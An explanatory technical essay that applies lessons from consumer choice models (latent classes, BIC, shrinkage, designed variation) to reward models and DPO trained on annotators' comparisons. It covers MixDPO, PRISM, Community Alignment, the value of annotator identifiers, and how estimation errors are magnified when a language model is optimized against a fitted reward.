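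In 1996, Wagner Kamakura, Byung-Do Kim and Jonathan Lee used a model in which classes of shoppers could differ in the structure of their decisions as well as in their preferences. For instance, some shoppers may choose a brand first and then a type of product, while others choose the type first. The order affects what they buy when their favourite is unavailable.

Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, modelled cut-offs directly by assuming that a person accepts a product if at least t of its m attributes are satisfactory. Each level of each attribute has a probability of being satisfactory, so a price of $2,000 for a stove can be acceptable, $5,000 unacceptable and $3,500 borderline. Suppose a product's three attributes are satisfactory with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. A person who requires all three to be satisfactory accepts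 the product with probability 0.36, compared with 0.85 for a person who requires at least two and 0.99 for a person who requires at least one. They estimate the attribute-level probabilities separately for each latent class and use BIC to choose both t and the number of classes.

In one application, 175 battery buyers marked which of 32 imaginary batteries they would consider buying. In another, people chose between personal computers. Models with cut-offs predicted about as well as models that add up attributes, but they described people's decisions differently and could forecast different market shares.

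An example with three yes-or-no features shows why the fit is similar. If each feature has a coefficient of 10 and a person accepts a product when its total exceeds a threshold, a threshold of 25 requires all three features, 15 requires two, and 5 requires one. A model that adds up attributes can therefore reproduce all three rules, and people who follow different rules look like people with identical tastes who differ only in how readily they buy. Coefficients of 10, 12 and 9 with a threshold of 25 would also require all three features, so the sizes of the coefficients don't reveal which feature matters most. Analysts who care about the decision process would do better to vary the attributes beyond the suspected cut-offs, or to ask people what they looked at.

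### A random scale for language models

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies the mixed logit to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward r is the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. Training fits the logistic function of β(r₁ − r₂) to the annotators' choices. Unlike a taste coefficient, β is one positive number, fixed in advance, that multiplies every difference in reward.

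MixDPO makes β random, with either a lognormal or a gamma distribution, and learns the distribution during training. The probability of a choice becomes the average of the logistic function over draws of β. Because every draw is positive, all annotators in the model agree on which answer is better and differ only in how reliably they pick it. MixDPO can represent a mixture of annotators with weights (2, −1) and (4, −2), but not one that also includes annotators with weights (−1, 2). It is the scale-only model with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of attributes. Imai and colleagues state in their limitations that they study the strength of preferences rather than their direction.

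They tested it on three sets of comparisons. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes controversial topics, and Community Alignment covers different cultures, though they used only its English part. Anthropic HH is about helpfulness and harmlessness, and they treat it as a relatively uniform control. They trained two small language models on each. GPT-4-Turbo then judged how often the answers beat those of the same model before preference training, on 425 test examples per data set:

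| Data and language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

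The lognormal version of MixDPO was never worse than DPO, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had significant gains with Pythia on PRISM and Community Alignment, and significant losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that MixDPO reduces to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. DPO also ran with β fixed at 0.1, while MixDPO could change both the average β and its spread, so a better or worse average may explain part of any difference.

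On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the margin, the average gap between the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, for every demographic group. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the margin depends on scale. A model can increase its margin without ranking more pairs correctly, by becoming more confident about those it already gets right.

A random β may help even if all annotators are alike. Averaging over β flattens the ends of the logistic curve, so a comparison that strongly contradicts the model has less influence on it. With the gamma distribution used at the start of training, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 50 units of reward has less than a third of the influence it has in ordinary DPO. This should protect the model from mislabelled comparisons.

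Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a data set. The variance was higher for PRISM and Community Alignment than for Anthropic HH. But MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison and doesn't link one annotator's choices, so identical annotators whose noise has long tails would produce the same curve. Opposite tastes can also raise the variance. In the earlier example, 70% of people have a coefficient of +2 on length and 30% have −2. Single comparisons from this population look exactly as they would if 40% had +2 and the rest didn't care about length. MixDPO would treat this population as one in which everybody likes longer answers, some strongly and most hardly at all.

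## Which of these lessons hold for reward models trained on annotators' comparisons?

A reward model is a logit fitted to stated choices, so the lessons of the earlier sections ought to apply to it. Whether they do depends on how many choices each person made, whether an identifier links them, and who decided how the options would differ. The table compares the diet product survey with three annotator datasets, whose counts come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment:

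| | Diet product survey | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices | 9,600 | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Choices per person | 16 | Unknown | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Identifier for each person | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Options per choice | 8 | 2 | Up to 4, then 2 | 4 |

The HH annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, far more than any conjoint survey could collect from one respondent. But the data don't show which annotator made which comparison, so an analyst has to treat each of the 169,352 comparisons as if a different person had made it.

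PRISM and Community Alignment do have identifiers, and at least some of their choices involve more than two answers. The disputed limits of binary comparisons therefore matter less for these datasets, unless a developer splits the choices into pairs.

Fox and colleagues' theorem also requires that tastes be independent of the options people see, and this condition is harder to meet. In PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants write their own prompts and rate the answers of up to four language models from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continues the conversation, and from the second turn on the participant rates two answers from that model alone. A participant's tastes thus influence both the topic and the later options. Using only the opening turns avoids the influence on later options, but there are only about five of these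 turns per person. Kirk and colleagues also found that personal characteristics predicted some topics, though every topic drew prompts from varied people.

Community Alignment gave annotators some prompts written in advance, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. This part of the data comes closest to a designed choice experiment.

### What an identifier is worth

Suppose two equally large classes disagree mildly about religion. Members of one pick the more traditional of two answers with probability 0.6, and members of the other with probability 0.4. An analyst who knows these figures assigns each annotator to the class that fits most of her comparisons:

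| Relevant comparisons per annotator | Annotators in the right class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 19 | 81% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 67 | 95% |

The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment annotator made 67, so linking each person's comparisons should help a great deal. But many recent mixture methods ignore annotator identifiers. *MiCRo* (2025), which mixes several Bradley-Terry reward models in proportions that depend on the prompt, assigns a class to each pair of answers. MoPLEx assigns one to each ranking, and MixDPO draws a new scale for every comparison. All three wrongly let the same annotator's tastes change from one judgment to the next.

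The case for linking comparisons rests mainly on the mathematics, which applies unchanged to reward models. Experiments with reward models have added little evidence so far. Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment with 32 linked comparisons per user was inconclusive.

### Answers that hardly differ

The table counts only relevant comparisons. A conjoint analyst makes sure prices vary, but in most annotator datasets the options are whatever a language model wrote.

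Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed by design on two dimensions of values, secular versus traditional and self-expression versus survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security). People's choices varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model contained a traditional answer. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model to write four answers together, with diverse values.

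If these shares applied to the two datasets, about three of a PRISM participant's 19 comparisons would include a traditional answer. Community Alignment used the second method, so about 40 of an annotator's 67 comparisons would include one. In the example, 65% of annotators end up in the right class with three such comparisons each, and 90% do with 40.

They also tested the effect on training by having a language model judge relabel PRISM's prompts as if everyone held one given value, then training two Llama models on the labels. With ordinary answers, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the fine-tuned models favoured that value hardly more often than before. With deliberately varied answers, they beat the models that hadn't been fine-tuned in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, according to the same judge. Every simulated annotator in a given run had the same taste, so disagreement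 can't explain why training on ordinary answers failed. Of the lessons from choice experiments, designed variation has the most direct support from language-model training.

### Shrinkage works for rating habits

Raj (2026) tested shrinkage on real annotators in *PEBS*. He trained one reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons and then predicted each participant's ratings as

rating = slope × reward + offset

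with a separate slope and offset for each person. The shrunken version pulls both towards the population's values, with the same weighting as in hierarchical Bayes. The errors below are on the 100-point scale, for ratings held out from these fits:

| Slope and offset | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Same for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

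Most of the improvement comes from separate estimates, and shrinkage adds less than 2%. This is roughly what one should expect, because PRISM has an average of 46 ratings per participant and a slope and an offset are only two parameters, so there is little noise for shrinkage to remove. There is much more noise to remove in conjoint studies, where 18 ratings may have to determine 13 coefficients.

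The correction also doesn't account for differences in taste. A positive slope and an offset can't change the order of two answers, so the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. When Raj shuffled the rewards to make them meaningless, part of the gain remained because some people give higher ratings than others, a habit that cancels out in comparisons.

The result therefore supports shrinkage for the way people use a rating scale. Shrinkage is needed even more for tastes, because there are only 19 comparisons to estimate thousands of weights. But the usual normal distribution, over 4,096 weights, has 8.4 million variances and covariances, which no annotator dataset could determine. Hierarchical Bayes can work only if the developer severely restricts the distribution.

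A membership model based on demographics would add very little, at least for rating habits. Raj compared six characteristics with the slopes and offsets. Only gender had a clear relationship, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

The slopes also suggest that people with exactly opposite tastes are rare in PRISM. This is encouraging, because comparisons that aren't linked to individual people fail to identify classes when some people's tastes are the exact reverse of others'. If 30% of participants had wanted the opposite of what the other 70% wanted, about 30% of the slopes should have been negative. Only one of 1,394 was negative after shrinkage, although shrinkage pulls slopes towards a positive mean and the reward model had seen most of these people's comparisons.

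### Scale without named attributes

An analyst with named attributes can tell a difference in scale from some differences in taste by comparing ratios of coefficients. A neural network's features have no names, and two networks with very different weights can produce the same rewards, but the developer can compare the rewards instead. If one class's reward differences are about twice the other's for every pair of answers, the logit formula implies that both classes rank the answers alike and the first chooses more consistently. As with named attributes, the developer can't tell whether the first class has stronger feelings or makes less random choices.

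Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and each worker's reliability together. A model of this kind assumes that everyone shares one set of rewards, and it multiplies those rewards by each worker's reliability. Careless workers then count for less, which is useful if carelessness is the only difference between people. But the choices of a careful worker with unusual tastes also contradict the shared rewards, and the model can account for them only by giving her a low reliability.

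Extra measurements help, as Hess and Rose argued for surveys. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a mean reward and a spread across people. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the choice shares the same. The paper proposes collecting two further labels, called anchors, that depend on the same underlying utilities. In a simulation with five independent votes per comparison, the model with anchors recovered the means and spreads best overall.

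Raj's slopes easily mix differences in how people use the rating scale with differences in taste. A person may have a low slope because she uses only the middle of the scale, or because her tastes are only weakly related to the pooled reward.

### Where BIC breaks down

Suppose a developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and gives each class a linear head, which is a list of 4,096 weights that turns the network's features into a reward. The resulting model is an ordinary latent class logit with many attributes. The developer has 20 comparisons from each of 1,500 annotators, or 30,000 in total, and wants to use BIC to choose the number of classes.

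Each additional class adds 4,096 weights and one class share. If BIC's sample size is the number of people, the penalty is 3.66 per parameter, or 14,981 for the class, so the log likelihood must rise by 0.50 nats (units of natural logarithm) per comparison for BIC to favor the extra class. The largest possible rise, from guessing at random to predicting every choice with certainty, is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per comparison. If the sample size is the number of comparisons, the required rise is 0.70 nats, which no data could produce.

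Even when annotators are sharply divided, a second class can improve the fit too little to satisfy BIC. In a population where 70% have a coefficient of +2 on length and 30% have −2, with answers one unit apart, a single logit has an average log-likelihood of −0.65 nats per comparison. A model with the two true classes averages about −0.40, since annotators still choose against their own taste 12% of the time. The gain of 0.25 nats is half of what BIC requires. BIC will nearly always select one class here, so that result is not evidence that the annotators agree.

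A lighter penalty, such as AIC's, can err the other way and favour too many classes. With 4,096 weights, a linear head can reproduce almost any pattern of choices in up to about 8,000 comparisons. If all 1,500 annotators chose by tossing coins, the developer could divide them into four arbitrary classes with 7,500 comparisons each, and every head would fit its class perfectly. The log likelihood would be about 0.54 nats per comparison higher than with a single head. AIC's penalty for the extra weights is only 0.41 nats per comparison, so AIC would favour four classes over one.

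More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. With Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators and 233,319 choices, an extra class needs to improve the fit by only 0.07 nats per choice on average. But if the class contains 5% of the annotators and they make 5% of the choices, the improvement must average 1.44 nats over their choices. That is more than the 1.39 nats gained by going from a random pick among four answers to certainty.

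One reply is to let the classes share most of their weights. Each head could be a common list of weights plus a mixture of two shared directions:

headₛ = w + a₁ₛu₁ + a₂ₛu₂

A further class then adds two numbers and a share, which raises the BIC penalty by 11 nats over the whole dataset, so the developer can again use BIC to choose the number of classes. But each direction u is a list of 4,096 weights, so BIC will penalize the second direction as heavily as it penalized the second class. The developer can avoid this penalty by fixing the directions beforehand, for instance as measures of length, caution and traditional values, which amounts to going back to named attributes.

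A better way to choose the number of classes is to test each model's predictions on new annotators, without counting parameters. The developer fits models with one to five classes to 1,200 annotators. For each remaining annotator, the developer estimates class probabilities from the first ten comparisons, then scores each model by the probability it assigns to the other ten. A class that only fits noise will lower this score.

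Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) do not fix the number of classes in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, which mentions reward models on pretrained features as an application. Their algorithm starts with many points in the space of weights and alternates between moving the points and adjusting their shares. They prove that, with enough points, the algorithm approaches the highest likelihood possible for weights of a limited size. However, their bounds on the error of the fitted choice probabilities grow with the number of features. The model also draws new weights for every observation, so it doesn't link a person's comparisons either.

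### Simulated annotators with known types

Researchers can test whether a mixture reward model recovers the true preferences only when they know those preferences, and few such models have been tested this way. In these tests, MoPLEx and the method of Chidambaram and colleagues did poorly with single pairwise comparisons and mostly better with more options.

*NUTMEG* (2025) studies labelling rather than rewards, but its design is worth copying. It simulates 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority with different opinions, and gives each annotator a separate rate of careless answers. A model then has to distinguish minority views from carelessness using about 17 labels per annotator. A reward model said to find classes of annotators should be able to pass an equivalent test with comparisons.

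The most thorough recovery study so far, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), concerns the preferences of language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young repeatedly asked seven models to compare 50 items in pairs. The items were jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. Many of the choices formed cycles, which the researchers tried to explain with a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, in which some choices are coin tosses.

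To validate the method, they generated choices from mixtures with one, two, three or five classes, and varied the correlation between the classes' scores from 0 to 0.8 and the average share of coin tosses from 5% to 90%. Recovery was good over most of this range. The estimated scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true ones in an example with one class and 0.95 in an example with five, where most of the error was in the smallest classes. The method failed when there were many classes with highly correlated scores, and when coin tosses dominated, whatever the number of classes. The paper's main text says that recovery is faithful for up to four classes, but the simulations it describes include no mixture of four.

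The first failure matters most for reward models. If two classes' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the classes agree on the order of about 80% of pairs. Annotators who disagree about politics or tone presumably still agree that an answer should be correct and readable, so their rewards may well be that similar. The study's data were also much richer than annotators' data. The study covered all 1,225 pairs of its 50 items and repeated each pair several times, whereas in PRISM every prompt comes from one person and its answers appear once. A method that struggles with the study's data is unlikely to do well on PRISM.

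### Class counts and starting values

The same study gives reasons to distrust the number of classes in a fitted mixture. The effective number for DeepSeek-R1's moral choices was 4.89, but the mixture allowed at most five classes, so a higher limit might have produced more. Multiple classes were also needed to fit several language models' comparisons of city populations, where only one ordering is correct. Chawla and colleagues attribute those classes to persistent errors about particular cities, such as Denver. A class in a reward model could likewise represent a mistake that some annotators share.

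For human choices in the moral dilemmas, they found one class that mostly protects children and pregnant women, with a weight of 59%, and another that protects doctors and executives, with 26%. The model draws a class for each comparison, not for each person, so the result is equally compatible with 26% of people holding the second view and with everyone choosing that way about a quarter of the time. Telling these apart requires identifiers that show which comparisons came from the same person.

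The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests continuous variation. In each of the five countries, people's average scores on the two dimensions of values had a single peak near the balanced answers. These averages come from perhaps seven prompts per dimension, so few that two neighbouring groups could blur into one, but they show no sign of widely separated groups. An analyst who fits classes to such a population should expect the number of classes to grow with the amount of data.

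Reward models still need to be estimated from several starting values. Four of the 29 mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to real choices failed the researchers' own convergence checks. With neural reward models, a developer can also easily start all the classes from identical values by copying the same pretrained network and initial head for each. The heads then need small random changes before expectation-maximization can separate them. Repeating the estimation takes little compute when only the heads are trained but much more when each class has a full network, so developers will be tempted to skip it with full networks, where the likelihood is most irregular. It is not known how often skipping it leads to a poor solution.

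### Hold out annotators and prompts

Raj's reward model was trained on comparisons by 1,113 participants and correctly predicted 64.0% of the comparisons by 278 others. It correctly predicted 68.3% for the group that he used to test the corrections, most of whom had contributed training data. The two sets of pairs may differ in other ways, but one would expect higher accuracy for people who contributed training data.

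Developers working with annotator data should hold out prompts as well as annotators, a precaution that conjoint surveys rarely need. When ten people in Community Alignment compare the same answers to a prompt, holding out three of them leaves those answers in the training data, and a network with billions of weights can memorise which one was popular. It would then seem to predict new people's choices well without having learned anything general about their tastes. PRISM participants write their own prompts, so new people bring new prompts, and either could cause a poor result. Community Alignment allows separate tests of new people on familiar prompts and familiar people on new ones.

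The September 2026 study's cross-validation holds out pairs of items, which is a fair test of whether a mixture can predict unseen comparisons by the same chooser. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ordering. This test doesn't cover predictions for a new chooser.

### Training a model to please a class

Developers use estimated tastes to decide what a language model will write, which magnifies any errors in those estimates, whereas demand forecasters use them to predict what people will choose from a list.

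Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Raheja and Pochhi give the solution: the trained model writes answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y) / c)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes a long answer and a short one equally often. In the population with coefficients of +2 and −2, a single logit gives the long answer a reward 0.63 higher:

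| Strength of penalty | Long answers with the single logit | Long answers with the +2 class's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |

With a penalty of 1, the trained model reproduces people's choices. Imai and colleagues describe 0.1 as a common default for DPO. At that value, the model gives nearly everyone long answers, although 35% of choices favoured the short one. A separate reward for each class helps if the developer knows who belongs to which class. A user whom the model wrongly puts in the +2 class will almost never get a short answer.

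Small errors matter more for the same reason. If a class likes two answers equally but the estimated rewards differ by 0.2, a forecaster predicts that the class will choose the overrated answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained model writes that answer 88% of the time.

A larger danger lies outside the range of the observed comparisons. Suppose a class's true reward for an answer of x hundred words is 2x − x²/4, which peaks at 400 words, and annotators saw only answers of 100 to 300 words. A linear reward fits their choices well. It predicts that 73% prefer 200 words to 100 and 73% prefer 300 to 200, where the true figures are 78% and 68%. Beyond 300 words the two part company:

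| Length in words | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 300 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 600 | 6.75 | 3.00 |
| 800 | 8.75 | 0.00 |

A firm that sells products like those in its survey would never notice the error. But training pushes a language model towards long answers because their estimated reward is high, and held-out comparisons from the same dataset do not reveal the error. Raheja and Pochhi describe the general pattern, in which the estimated reward keeps rising as the model moves away from its starting point, while the true reward peaks and then falls.

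Small classes suffer more from this, since their rewards rest on fewer comparisons. Suppose candidate answers differ in true reward with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a class of 1,200 annotators and 1 for a class of 300. The developer picks the best of 100 candidates by estimated reward:

| | Estimated reward of the pick | True reward of the pick |
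|---|---|---|
| Class of 1,200 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Class of 300 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The minority gets worse answers than the majority, yet its estimated reward is higher. A developer who checked fairness by comparing the two groups' average rewards would conclude that the minority was better served.

Few experiments have optimized a model against an individual's or a class's reward. In a small one by Raj, training against an uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved some distance from its starting point, while training against the shrunken version did not. Multiplying a reward by a slope has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it, so a stronger penalty might also have prevented the collapse.

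According to Raheja and Pochhi, methods that learn from a fixed dataset need comparisons that cover everything the trained model might write, whereas methods that sample new answers during training need comparisons that cover only what the best model would write. But the new answers can correct the reward only after someone compares them, and correcting a class's reward requires comparisons by members of that class. If the class makes up 5% of annotators, a developer without annotator identifiers would have to recruit about 20 new people to find each member. A developer with identifiers can go back to the annotators whose earlier choices placed them in the class.
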